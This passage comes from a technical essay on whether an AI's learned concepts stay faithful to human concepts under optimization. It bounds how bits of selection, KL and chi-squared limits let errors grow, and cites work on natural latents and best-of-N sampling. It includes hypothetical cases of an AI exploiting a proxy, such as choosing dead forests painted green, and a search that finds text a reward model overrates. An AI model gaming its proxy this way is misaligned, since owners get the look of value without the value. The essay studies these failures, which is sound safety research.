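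Requiring the error to be small everywhere is slightly stronger than necessary. The proof uses the error at only two states, and in only one direction at each, so it is enough that the proxy never overstates a reachable state by more than η and doesn't understate the best one by more than η. It can badly underrate all the other good states. The dialogue also mentions that larger errors may be harmless where both the proxy and the true value are very low, since an optimizer will usually avoid those states. But a single reachable state that the proxy greatly overrates can break the guarantee, however unlikely that state is under the base distribution.

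A uniform bound is hard to meet for a yes-or-no latent. If a person values a forest only when its trees are alive, the translation either judges a particular forest correctly or gets its value wrong by the full difference between a living forest and a dead one. If that difference is more than η, the bound holds only if the disagreement set contains no reachable states. The bound is easier to meet for a latent such as temperature, because an estimate can be off by just a tenth of a degree in every state.

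Many AI systems choose one action at a time, using an estimate of how much value will eventually follow from each state. *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) presents and slightly tightens a 1987 result by Bertsekas, which limits the loss from acting on such an estimate when its errors are small everywhere. *Upper bounds on policy loss* gives the limit as 2γη/(1 − γ). Here η is the largest error in the estimate of long-run value, and γ is the discount factor, the weight on value one step later relative to value now.

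The formula adds up one loss per step. Each choice can lose up to 2γη because it depends on estimates of the next state's value, which are multiplied by γ. Each later loss is discounted by another factor of γ, so the total is at most 2γη(1 + γ + γ² + …), or 198η when γ = 0.99. Uniform accuracy therefore still gives a guarantee for long sequences of choices, but the estimates must be much more accurate than for a single choice. The same source considers the bound likely to be loose.

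### Which kind of error the theorems limit

People who disagree about whether a slightly wrong concept is dangerous may mean different things by "slightly". Some may mean that the resulting value is nearly right in every reachable state, in which case the 2η bound applies and strong optimization is safe. Others may mean only that the concept is nearly right on average, so it may still be completely wrong in the state the optimizer chooses.

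Wentworth and Lorell's natural-latent theorems start from errors averaged under the base distribution and bound another average error under the same distribution. A particular concept may well be accurate everywhere, but the evidence for that has to come from outside the theorems, such as from the physics of the system.

An average bound does imply a uniform one if every reachable state has a base probability greater than ε/2, because the disagreement set is then too improbable to contain any of them. In the toy example, each mixed combination has a probability of 1 in 800, so a bound below 0.0025 bits would rule out disagreement on any of them. The real world has vastly more states, and most of them are far less probable.

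Even when the error is zero, the exact theorem doesn't cover states to which the base distribution gives no probability. In the first version of the toy example, the mixed combinations have probability zero, and Alice's and Bob's labels count as the same latent. If the agents were mistaken and a mixed combination occurred, one label would be "low" and the other "high".

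## How selection multiplies the error

A translation that fails in 1% of cases under the base distribution will fail more often if an optimizer makes those cases more common. The increase depends on how far the optimizer can shift the probabilities, so a guarantee about the optimized world needs a measure of optimization strength as well as a bound on the error.

### Bits of optimization

The usual measure of optimization power comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It ranks all possible outcomes by how much the optimizer prefers them, then finds the fraction at least as good as the one the optimizer achieved. The power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of one over that fraction. The second-best of eight outcomes counts as 2 bits, because a quarter of the outcomes are at least that good. An outcome in the top millionth counts as about 20 bits.

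Simple counting treats all outcomes as equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the count with a default distribution of what would happen without the optimizer. An outcome then has 2 bits of optimization if the default probability of doing at least that well was 1/4. A commenter on that post objects that choosing the default is basically the whole problem, since a taco is a likelier outcome in Berkeley than in a desert. This is a fair objection to bits as a general measure of ability, but it matters less here because the error ε is an average under the base distribution, so the bits have to refer to that distribution too.

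Bits measure how unlikely a result is under the base distribution, not how much effort it takes to produce. Turning 100 coins heads up by hand takes a few minutes and counts as 100 bits relative to random tosses. Getting the same result by repeatedly tossing all 100 coins would take about 10³⁰ attempts. An AI that can act directly on the world may therefore move very far from the base distribution with little effort.

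Yudkowsky's measure also scores single outcomes, so luck affects the score. A random draw with no optimization scores 1.44 bits on average, because it sometimes lands near the top. A bound on errors has to cover everything the optimizer might do, so it has to rely on a property of the whole procedure. From here on, n bits of optimization means picking an outcome at random from a set that has probability 2⁻ⁿ under the base distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) suggests that a similar procedure could model an agent that takes random acceptable actions.

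With 2 bits of optimization, the set has a base probability of one quarter. Every state in it becomes four times likelier, and every other state becomes impossible. The *density ratio* of a state is how many times likelier it is under the optimized distribution than under the base distribution. For n bits of optimization, this ratio is 2ⁿ inside the set and 0 outside.

### Best-of-N sampling

A common optimizer draws N samples from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers use it with language models by generating N answers to a question and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest. The reward model is trained to predict which answers people prefer.

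Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability that a particular answer wins, assuming that no two answers have the same score. Let F be the probability that a random answer scores no higher than this one, and let F₋ be the probability that it scores strictly lower. The answer then wins with probability

Fᴺ − F₋ᴺ.

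F and F₋ differ by the answer's base probability, p. The expression factors into p times a sum of N terms, each at most 1, so the answer wins with probability at most Np. A quicker argument gives the same bound: an answer can win only if it appears in at least one of the N draws, and the chance of that is at most Np. The density ratio of best-of-N is therefore at most N, or log₂ N bits.

Only rare answers near the very top in quality get close to this limit. With N = 16, the best answer becomes up to 16 times likelier, while a rare answer of median quality becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Common answers can't reach the limit, even the best ones. In an example from Beirami and colleagues with two equally likely outcomes, best-of-N can at most double the probability of the better one, however large N is.

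### Each bit can double the error

Let P be the base distribution, Q the optimized distribution, D the disagreement set and δ its base probability. Suppose that no state has a density ratio above 2ⁿ. Then every state in D is at most 2ⁿ times likelier than before, and adding up those states gives

Q(D) ≤ 2ⁿ · P(D) = 2ⁿδ.

The bound on conditional entropy grows by the same factor. With Λ as the recovered latent and Λ′ as the human latent, the proof takes three steps:

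1. H_Q(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ E_Q[−log₂ P(Λ′ | Λ)]. The right side is a cross-entropy, the average number of bits someone needs to predict the human latent in the optimized world with the probabilities they learned before optimization. Someone who learned the new probabilities would need no more than that.
2. E_Q[−log₂ P(Λ′ | Λ)] ≤ 2ⁿ · E_P[−log₂ P(Λ′ | Λ)]. The quantity inside the brackets is never negative, and no state has become more than 2ⁿ times likelier.
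3. E_P[−log₂ P(Λ′ | Λ)] = H_P(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε, by the original guarantee.

Together these give H_Q(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ 2ⁿε. Because the argument bounds the cross-entropy, the result holds both for someone who keeps using the old translation and for someone who updates it. It doesn't cover an optimizer that reaches states with zero base probability, since the density ratio there is infinite.

For Carol's coin, Wentworth and Lorell's theorem allows an uncertainty of 0.12 bits, which limits wrong guesses to 6% of cases. Each bit of optimization doubles this limit, to 12%, 24%, 48% and then 96% at four bits. Slightly above 4 bits, at about best-of-17, the limit reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything. The entropy bound stops being useful sooner, at about 3 bits, or roughly best-of-8, where it reaches 1 bit, the most uncertainty a yes-or-no latent can have. Both bounds therefore fail under weak optimization.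 Beirami and colleagues say they are generally interested in best-of-N with N up to about 1,000, or 10 bits.

### Why the factor can't be smaller

The factor of 2ⁿ can't be lowered without further assumptions, because an optimizer that produces only outcomes in the disagreement set D reaches the bound 2ⁿδ. This optimizer multiplies the probability of each state in D by 1/δ, which takes log₂(1/δ) bits, or 4.06 bits for δ = 6%. At that strength, the bound and the actual probability of disagreement are both exactly 1.

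A weaker optimizer can also reach the limit by multiplying the probability of every disagreement state by 2ⁿ and reducing all other probabilities in proportion, which makes Q(D) exactly 2ⁿδ. The entropy bound is also tight. If the 0.12 bits of uncertainty come entirely from 12% of cases with even odds, selecting those cases takes 3.06 bits of optimization and raises the average uncertainty to 1 bit.

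Best-of-N is a little less efficient because its N samples may include no disagreements. The winner lies in D only if at least one sample does, so the probability of disagreement is at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ. For δ = 6%, this bound is about 65% for best-of-17 and 95% for best-of-50. Protection declines gradually through the point where the simpler bound stops being informative, but little is left beyond it.

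### An optimized coin

Without selection, someone who knows only the bias of Carol's coin wrongly guesses which side comes up more often in about 1.3% of batches.

Suppose an optimizer now chooses coins with a bias close to one half. The table uses the same normal approximation as before, and its last column gives the original error rate times 2ⁿ.

| Biases the optimizer selects | Bits | Wrong guesses | Limit from the inequality |
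|---|---|---|---|
| all, from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| within 1/32 of one half | 4 | 19.7% | 20.2% |
| within 0.005 of one half | 6.6 | 44% | none |
| within 0.0005 of one half | 10 | 49% | none |

The first four bits of selection increase the error almost as much as the inequality allows, because they mostly remove coins for which the guess was nearly always right and hardly any of the coins that cause errors. The growth then slows, and at 6.6 bits the error rate is about 35 times the original, although the density ratio is 100. The guess is wrong half the time on a perfectly fair coin, so an optimizer that selects only on the bias can't raise the error rate above one half.

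An optimizer that also selects using the flips can keep only the pairs of a coin and a batch in which the batch's majority contradicts the coin's bias, which makes the guess wrong every time. These pairs have a base probability of 1.3%, so selecting them takes only 6.3 bits. That is slightly fewer bits than it takes to select biases within 0.005 of one half, and the resulting error rate is more than twice as high.

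An optimizer that samples states and ranks them only by the recovered latent doesn't change how likely each value of the human latent is, given the recovered one. If the human latent has only two possible values, the best translation is therefore wrong at most half the time. This limit may not hold if the optimizer's choices also depend on other features of the state, or if it intervenes in the world instead of sampling from it.

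### Three limits on an optimizer

A limit on the density ratio is strict because it must hold at every state. Developers usually control an average instead. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training language models on human preferences, rewards the model for answers that score well and penalizes its KL divergence from the original model. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) recommend penalizing the chi-squared (χ²) divergence instead.

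All three measures start from the density ratio Q(s)/P(s):

- The maximum density ratio is its largest value at any state.
- The chi-squared divergence is its average under the optimized distribution, minus 1.
- The KL divergence is the average of its logarithm under the optimized distribution.

*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) reviews a family of measures that includes the KL divergence, the logarithm of 1 + χ² and the logarithm of the maximum density ratio. For any pair of distributions, the three come in that order, from smallest to largest. With logarithms in base 2, a density-ratio limit of 4, a chi-squared limit of 3 and a KL limit of 2 bits are all 2-bit limits, so they can be compared fairly. An optimizer that meets the density-ratio limit also meets the other two, but one that meets the KL limit may greatly exceed the others.

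Every measure in the family gives the same number of bits for an optimizer that only selects a set. For example, always landing in the disagreement set takes log₂(1/δ) bits under all of them. The measures give different numbers for an optimizer that lands there only some of the time.

Suppose δ = 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, and let q be the probability of disagreement after optimization. An optimizer achieves the largest q by scaling up the probabilities of all disagreement states by one factor and scaling down those of all other states by another. Any further variation would use up part of the limit without raising q. Each limit then becomes a condition on q and δ alone.

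**Density ratio of at most 4.** The disagreement states become q/δ times likelier, so q ≤ 4δ, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶.

**Chi-squared divergence of at most 3.** The condition is

q²/δ + (1 − q)²/(1 − δ) − 1 ≤ 3.

The second term can't be negative, so q²/δ is at most 4. This gives q ≤ 2√δ = 2⁻⁹, or about 0.2%. Solving the full condition lowers the bound to 0.17%.

**KL divergence of at most 2 bits.** The condition is

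q log₂(q/δ) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − δ)) ≤ 2.

For such a small δ, the left side is almost exactly 20q − h(q), where h(q) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability q. Since h(q) is at most 1, q can't exceed 3/20, or 15%. Solving numerically gives a limit of about 13%.

The same 2-bit budget thus allows four disagreements in a million under the strictest limit and about one in eight under the loosest. Making the original disagreements another million times rarer widens the gap:

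| Limit | Worst case for δ = 2⁻²⁰ | Worst case for δ = 2⁻⁴⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| density ratio of 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| chi-squared of 3 | 0.17% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| KL of 2 bits | 13% | 6% |

Under a density-ratio limit, the worst case falls in proportion to δ. Under a chi-squared limit, it falls with the square root of δ, and under a KL limit, only about as fast as 1/log₂(1/δ). A much better translation therefore adds very little protection if only a KL limit constrains the optimizer.

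### Why KL protects least

KL protects so little because it averages the logarithm of the density ratio. In the 13% case, each disagreement state has become about 134,000 times more likely, but the logarithm of 134,000 is only 17 bits. These states occur 13% of the time, so they add 2.2 bits to the average, and the other states, which have become slightly rarer, lower the total to 2. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and comes to about 17,000 for the same optimizer, far above the limit of 3. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the penalty grows linearly with the logarithm of the ratio under KL but exponentially under chi-squared.

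In an extreme example, Kwa and colleagues used a search algorithm to find text that a reward model scored highly. The base model, Llama 2-chat, would have written the highest-scoring text with a probability of only about 2⁻¹⁹³³. Yet a model that produces this text 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like Llama, has a KL divergence of only about 19 bits. A density-ratio limit would have to allow more than 1,900 bits to permit the same behaviour. In this case there was little incentive for that behaviour, because it raised the average score by just 0.026, and simply selecting high-scoring answers would have raised it far more for the same KL divergence.

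It is also hard to tell from a KL figure alone how the optimizer reached it. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves upper bounds on several divergences for best-of-N. The KL divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and the chi-squared divergence is at most (N − 1)²/(2N − 1). Best-of-4 meets the density-ratio limit of 4, best-of-7 meets the chi-squared limit of 3, and best-of-9 meets the KL limit of 2 bits. Best-of-9 can make disagreement at most nine times more likely, or about 9 × 10⁻⁶ in the example, while another optimizer within the same KL limit reaches 13%. Most of the protection with best-of-9 comes from the sampling procedure, which can only return one of its nine draws.

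### Small errors and rare errors under chi-squared

Chi-squared limits work well when the translation is slightly off everywhere, as it might be for temperature. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) analyses a reward model whose squared error is small on average under the original policy. After optimization, the model's average error is at most √(1 + χ²) times the original root-mean-square error. With a chi-squared limit of 3, this factor is 2, so a temperature estimate with a root-mean-square error of 0.01°C would be off by at most 0.02°C on average.

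The same rule explains the 0.2% figure for a yes-or-no latent. Each translation has an error of 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, so the mean squared error is δ and its root is √δ. For δ = 2⁻²⁰, the root-mean-square error is about 0.1%, and the optimizer can double it. Squaring gives large, rare errors more weight than their frequency alone would.

Laidlaw and colleagues obtain a related guarantee for a proxy whose correlation with the true reward is r under the base policy. The true reward must improve if the proxy improves by more than √((1 − r²)χ²) standard deviations. With r = 0.99 and a chi-squared divergence of 3, a proxy gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation is enough. At the divergence of 17,000 that the 2-bit KL limit allowed, the required gain is about 18 standard deviations.

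### Many small choices

All these limits have to apply to the states an AI reaches, and limiting its individual actions may not be enough. If each of 1,000 successive choices can make an action at most 1% more likely than before, a sequence of actions can become about 21,000 times more likely. That is more than 14 bits of optimization, though each step adds only about 0.014 bits.

In a simulation of diabetes treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues compare two policies with similar distributions of actions. One is slightly more likely to give less insulin because its proxy reward counts the cost of the drug. These small differences in dose add up until typical glucose levels are far outside the healthy range. The difference between the policies is therefore much clearer in patients' glucose levels than in individual doses.

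### What the optimizer selects for

The bounds above describe the worst optimizer that each limit permits, and a particular optimizer may produce much less error. For example, an optimizer that selects coins with a bias above 0.9 uses 3.3 bits, for which the inequality allows the error to grow tenfold. The error actually falls from 1.3% to practically zero, because these coins are far from fair.

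Many bits of optimization may also be unrelated to the translation. For example, turning 100 unrelated coins heads up makes the complete state of the world 2¹⁰⁰ times likelier but doesn't change how often Carol's guess is wrong. We only need to count the bits that affect the recovered and human latents together, because the translation is equally accurate in any two states that give both latents the same values. For an AI with a broad effect on the world, this count could be far below its total optimization power. Whether those bits raise or lower the error depends on whether the proxy gives high scores to states in the disagreement set.

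## When optimization changes which latent is natural

The 2ⁿ inequality limits how often a fixed translation between the same two latents fails under the optimized distribution, but it doesn't guarantee that either latent is still natural there. For example, after a heat pump has run between the two halves of a gas, no single temperature describes what they have in common. An AI that keeps learning will model the world it has helped to create, and its most useful latents there may not match the ones people started with.

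Selection can also create a natural latent. Two fair coin tosses are independent, so a constant is an exact natural latent over them. Keeping only the pairs that match takes 1 bit of optimization. Each coin then determines the other, and their shared result is a 1-bit natural latent. The constant's mediation error rises from 0 to 1 bit, so the 2ⁿ inequality doesn't apply to mediation, because any multiple of 0 is still 0. If a latent mediates exactly, n bits of selection can raise its mediation error to at most n bits, but the increase can be far larger if it only nearly mediates.

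### A channel that copies or outputs noise

In June 2024, Wentworth and Lorell published an extreme example in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. A communication channel takes a random input X₁ of a million bits and produces an output X₂ of a million bits. According to one hypothesis, the channel copies its input perfectly. According to the other, its output is random noise. Alice is almost sure that it copies and Bob is almost sure that it doesn't, but each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵:

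Pᴬ = (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) · copy + 2⁻⁵⁰ · noise

Pᴮ = 2⁻⁵⁰ · copy + (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) · noise

Alice expects the input and output to match. Bob gives any particular matching pair about 2⁵⁰ times less probability than she does, so D(Pᴬ‖Pᴮ) is about 50 bits. The same reasoning for pairs that don't match shows that D(Pᴮ‖Pᴬ) is also about 50 bits.

Each agent has an excellent natural latent:

- **Alice's latent is the message, X₁.** It mediates exactly. The output also reveals it unless the channel produced noise. That has a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ and would leave a million bits of uncertainty, so the redundancy error is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits.
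- **Bob's latent is a constant.** It has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is also about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits under his distribution.

These errors are tens of millions of times smaller than the error for Carol's coin. But Alice's latent contains a million bits of information about the world and Bob's contains none, so nobody could compute hers from his. This is consistent with the uniqueness theorem, which applies when both latents are evaluated under the same distribution. Under Alice's distribution, Bob's constant leaves about a million bits of dependence unexplained, so the theorem gives no guarantee in this case.

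Wentworth and Lorell had hoped to show that if two agents' distributions are within ε bits of each other, their natural latents differ by at most a fixed multiple of ε, but the example rules this out. With an N-bit channel and a probability of 2⁻ᴹ for the other hypothesis, the latents' errors are about N/2ᴹ bits and the distributions differ by about M bits, but the latents differ by N bits. For M = 100 and N = 2⁵⁰, the errors are below 10⁻¹⁵ bits, the distributions differ by about 100 bits, and the latents differ by about 10¹⁵ bits.

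A disagreement much smaller than fifty bits can have the same effect. Suppose the million-bit channel is off 4,999 times out of 5,000, and both ends show only zeros when it is off. Alice and Bob agree about all of this and disagree only about what happens when the channel is on. The divergence between their distributions falls to 0.01 bits, but Alice's latent still carries 200 bits more than Bob's on average.

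### Why 50 bits is enough

If Bob compares the input and output one bit at a time, each match is one bit of evidence for copying, because it is twice as likely under copying as under noise. After 50 matches he should consider the two hypotheses about equally likely, and after 70 he should favour copying by about a million to one. Alice can rule out copying after a single mismatch, because a perfect copier never makes one. Either of them can change their mind completely after checking a tiny fraction of the million bits.

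Selection has the same effect as evidence. Under Bob's distribution, the input and output match with a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, so an optimizer that keeps only matching pairs uses 50 bits. The pairs it keeps follow the copying hypothesis exactly. Keeping only mismatched pairs from Alice's distribution also takes 50 bits and leaves almost pure noise. The uncertainty about the message given the output then rises from 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits to a million, close to the 2ⁿ inequality's limit of 1,000,051 bits.

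Selection can cause this problem even if Alice and Bob agree completely at the start. Both could start with Bob's distribution and agree on a constant as their latent. After 50 bits of optimization, half of what it takes to turn 100 coins heads up, both would need a latent that carries a million bits. Their earlier agreement about the constant doesn't guarantee anything about how they will model the message.

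### How serious the counterexample is

One reply is that KL divergence is the wrong measure of closeness. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their two distributions are intuitively very different, but are reluctant to give up KL because it fits well with information theory and thermodynamics. The distributions are far apart by other measures. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two agents give to the same event, is almost 1, its maximum. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is almost at its maximum of 1 bit.

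A theorem that required closeness by either measure would exclude the original example, but it might not exclude the channel that is usually off. For that channel, the total variation distance is only 0.0002 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.0002 bits, yet the latents differ by 200 bits because a message can carry so much information. If the channel carried a single bit, the latents would differ by only 0.0002 bits on average. A different measure of closeness may help most with concepts that have few possible values.

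Alice and Bob make different predictions, so they could also settle their disagreement by experiment, using the channel just once. But the experiment would only settle how the world is now, and an optimizer could still change it. If the channel really does output noise, testing it beforehand only confirms Bob's model, which stops being accurate once the optimizer has acted.

A commenter on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* doubts that real agents would derive one latent from the whole mixture. People with two incompatible hypotheses usually keep separate concepts for each and assign each hypothesis a probability. Averaging the hypotheses is fine for setting betting odds, but someone making a plan has to choose between them or prepare for both.

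This works well for the channel. Let Γ record whether the channel copied and, if it did, the message. Γ mediates exactly. Either end of the channel alone determines Γ except for whether copying took place, which has an entropy of only h(2⁻⁵⁰), or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits, under both agents' distributions. Γ is therefore a natural latent for both Alice and Bob, with an error about 20,000 times smaller than those of the latents they started with. Even if the two hypotheses become equally likely, its error is only 1 bit. Agents who consider the same hypotheses can share a latent while holding opposite beliefs about which hypothesis is true, provided they thought of the relevant hypothesis in advance.

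The same reader also asks whether a sharp change of concepts is undesirable. If two theories compete to explain the brain's activity, one experiment may decide between them, and researchers who read about it should then change how they divide up the brain. The amount of information they need has little to do with the size of the brain. They could replicate the experiment from raw data, study the paper, or trust the abstract. Another commenter expects such sudden changes, like phase changes in physics, but would be more comfortable if they were rare.

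This seems right for an agent that only wants to predict the world, since a good model should include the message if the channel begins to copy. But it is a problem for someone whose values refer to the old concept. Suppose Alice cares about "the message" and the channel then starts to output noise. There are now two unrelated strings, and the theory doesn't determine which of them, if either, she should care about. So an AI could have the right concepts for the new world and still not know what she wants.

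### Latents that survive a change of distribution

Wentworth and Lorell suggest requiring natural latents to be robust to updates. Their candidate is a latent built by resampling the observables. It replaces each part of the world with a fresh draw from that part's distribution given all the other parts, and the collection of fresh draws is the latent. Any information that the parts share survives, because the other parts still determine it, while details specific to one part become noise. (The flawed proof of 2025 resampled the latent instead.)

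For Alice, this latent is usually two copies of the message. For Bob, it is usually two unrelated strings, with a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance that it contains the true input and the same chance that it contains the true output. The two latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal about the channel. But Alice and Bob nearly agree on what each value of the latent would mean, since their predictions given that value differ by only about 100 bits on average. For example, if the latent contained two identical strings, Bob would also conclude that the channel had copied its input.

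About a month after the original post, the authors added a general bound for any two distributions. The argument has three steps:

1. The average divergence between the agents' predictions given the latent is at most the divergence between their joint distributions over the observables and the latent.
2. That joint divergence equals D(Pᴬ‖Pᴮ) plus one term for each part of the world, which measures how differently the agents resample that part.
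3. Each of these terms is at most D(Pᴬ‖Pᴮ).

With n parts, the total is at most (n + 1) · D(Pᴬ‖Pᴮ). The bound is 150 bits for the channel, not far above the actual 100, but about 50,000 bits for a thousand parts with the same 50-bit disagreement. Wentworth and Lorell call the bound mediocre and recommend using few variables at a time, but their proof that the resampled latent is nearly as natural as any alternative needs at least three variables. The bound also limits only disagreement about what a given value of the latent means. The agents may still disagree completely about which value it has, and a person who wants an AI to act on a concept needs agreement on both.

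Wentworth and Lorell also proved a theorem about mixtures that makes robustness more precise. Suppose that the base distribution is a mixture of several possible worlds, and that the same rule computes the latent from the observables in all of them. The mixture's redundancy error is at least the weighted average of the errors in the separate worlds. None of those errors can be negative, so in a world with weight α, the error is at most

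ε/α,

where ε is the mixture's error. A latent that is redundant to within 0.001 bits overall could therefore have an error of 0.1 bits in a world with a weight of 1%. Selecting that world takes log₂(1/α) bits of optimization, so the factor 1/α is again 2ⁿ.

The same bound holds for mediation, but only if small changes in the weights leave the mediation error unchanged, to a first approximation. Bob's constant badly fails this condition, because each percentage point of weight that moves from noise to copying adds about 10,000 bits to its mediation error.

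A latent that is natural to within ε for every choice of weights avoids the factor 1/α, because a single world is a mixture with all its weight on that world. Γ meets this requirement with an error of at most 1 bit. In a collection of pictures of red cars and red apples, a latent that describes cars may do well when 99% of the pictures show cars, but a latent that works for any proportion has to be closer to redness. If people could list all the worlds an AI might bring about, they could look for latents that are natural across the whole list, but the theorem guarantees nothing about a world missing from it.

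### Selecting a state and building it

So far the optimizer has chosen among states that the base distribution already produces. An AI can also intervene in the world and produce combinations that would hardly ever occur otherwise.

In the earlier mirror example, suppose the room is cold half the time, and fog and goose pimples appear exactly when it is cold. Whether the room is cold is an exact natural latent over the mirror and the skin. Someone who searches for rooms with fogged mirrors uses 1 bit of optimization and finds only cold rooms. Someone who breathes on every mirror also gets fogged mirrors, but half of the rooms are still warm. Those warm rooms combine a fogged mirror with smooth skin, which has probability zero under the base distribution, so no selection bound applies. Even if this combination had a base probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, breathing on the mirrors would make it 2³⁹ times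 likelier.

The intervention also changes which latent is natural. Every mirror is now fogged, so its state gives no information about the temperature and is independent of the skin. The only natural latent over the mirror and the skin is therefore a constant.

Researchers in causal inference write the probability of X₂ after observing that X₁ = x as P(X₂ | X₁ = x), and its probability after setting X₁ to x as P(X₂ | do(X₁ = x)). The theorem's agreement assumption covers only the first kind. If Alice believed that fogged mirrors cause goose pimples and Bob believed that cold causes both, they would make identical predictions about undisturbed rooms and so satisfy the assumption. But if someone fogged a mirror by breathing on it, Alice would think goose pimples had become more likely and Bob would not.

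For this reason, the reader who questioned KL divergence suggests a measure of distance that accounts for interventions. Agents use concepts to control the world as well as to predict it, so two distributions would count as close if similar policies worked well in both. This seems to fit the problem better, but it would need a new theorem. Including the AI's possible actions in the base distribution would be simpler, but it would help only with actions to which the model already assigns reasonably high probability.

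### Agents that only nearly agree

Wentworth and Lorell's theorems assume exact agreement about the observables. In a discussion of their paper, a reader pointed out that if the theorems also held under approximate agreement, there would have to be an approximate mapping from a superintelligence's concepts to human concepts wherever it didn't predict the world much better than humans do. Wentworth agreed with this reasoning but said the theorems aren't always robust to approximate agreement.

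Another reader proposed that a human and an AI could start in agreement, and that after the AI learned more about the observables, the human could work out the value of their own latent from the AI's. Wentworth replied that he expected such updates to run into the same robustness problem. This is a serious gap, because people usually want a powerful AI for what it can learn or do that they can't.

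Wentworth offered a version of the theory based on program length as a partial workaround. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* presents it for Solomonoff inductors, idealized learners that consider every program that could have produced their data and favour the shortest. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that computes y from x.

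In this version, Λ mediates if Λ and a separate string of details for each data point together come within ε bits of the shortest description of all the data. Λ′ is redundant if, for each data point, Λ′ and some details come within ε′ bits of the shortest description of that point alone. Then

K(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)),

where x is the whole dataset and O( ) allows for an unspecified constant factor. A short program can therefore compute Λ′ from Λ.

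This version avoids the tiny-mixtures problem because the latent depends on what the channel did. If the channel copied a random message, both Alice and Bob save a million bits by describing the message once instead of twice. A 50-bit difference between their prior beliefs adds only about 50 bits to the error. Likewise, if two agents use different programming languages, the error can grow by the length of a translator between the languages.

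But both agents must see the same data, which the post calls its "most egregious simplification", and a reader reasonably asked how this avoids the original problem. The bound is also too coarse for small concepts. For a million random bits, log K(x) is about 20 bits before the unknown constant is added, while the answer to a yes-or-no question has only 1 bit. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Another researcher noted that the post contains no rigorous example of such a latent.

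The post's main illustration also shows why the result may not hold under strong optimization. A customer points at an unfamiliar drink, and the bartender makes another of the same kind by combining what those drinks share with new random details. The customer gets roughly what they expected because both of them have found nearly the same description of what the drinks share. An optimizer would instead search for the details that score highest. If the scoring rule is simple, the search itself is a short description of those details, so they aren't the random noise that the argument requires. The guarantee for ordinary drinks of that kind therefore doesn't extend to the highest-scoring one.

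## When the optimizer is drawn to the states of disagreement

Suppose an AI manages forests and judges from satellite images whether the trees are alive, while the owner cares about the trees on the ground. Half of all forests are alive. The image is wrong about the trees 1% of the time, the same rate at which the labels conflict in the toy example, and half of those errors are dead forests that look green. If the AI picks at random from the forests that look green, it picks a dead one 1% of the time. Searching more forests doesn't change this, because every green image gets the same score.

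Suppose the AI also gets credit for saving money. Living trees need water and firebreaks, and green paint is cheaper. A dead forest painted green gets full marks for looking alive and extra marks for its low cost, so the AI chooses one whenever it can. Dead forests that look green make up 0.5% of the base distribution, so always landing on one takes only 7.6 bits of optimization. The translation is still as accurate on average over the base distribution, but it is wrong about every forest the AI chooses.

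A disagreement set therefore does harm only if the optimizer can reach a state in the set and the proxy scores that state at least as high as the best states it scores correctly. Errors that score good states too low, such as classifying living forests as dead, matter much less.

Redundancy can help because it lets an AI read the same latent in more than one place. If the AI gave a forest the top score only when both the image and a ground survey showed living trees, any conflict between them would lower the score, so the AI would avoid it. This works less well if one trick can falsify every reading, and it doesn't work at all if every reading leaves out the same distinction, as with the dam that might break.

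### Features that compete for resources

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that explains why an optimizer might end up with painted forests. A state of the world is a list of features, such as how much happiness and how much beauty it contains. True value depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Increasing any feature uses resources, which are limited. Maximizing the proxy therefore drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because the resources used for it could raise the proxy instead.

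In Neth's example, the true value is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and the budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best allowed state has 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Optimizing a proxy that counts only x leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. Someone who started with 3 of each, a total of 6, ends up worse off, but someone who started with 2 of each gains slightly. The loss is limited because y cannot fall below 0. If y could fall to −10, the same proxy would lead to a total of about −5.7.

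Neth proposes a condition, called Actual Balance, under which maximizing the proxy eventually leaves the world worse than it started. Some feature that the proxy leaves out must currently be above its minimum, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum must be worse than the current one. The theorem doesn't establish how soon the harm occurs, and maximizing the proxy may well improve matters for a while.

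For a recovered latent, the resources that an omitted feature requires therefore matter, as well as how often the omission makes a difference. A stronger dam takes more concrete, so an AI that builds dams without tracking whether they break will tend to save concrete by building weaker ones. If the omitted feature required no extra resources, or came automatically with the features that the proxy includes, the optimizer would gain nothing by reducing it. One omission can thus be much more dangerous than another with the same ε.

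### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

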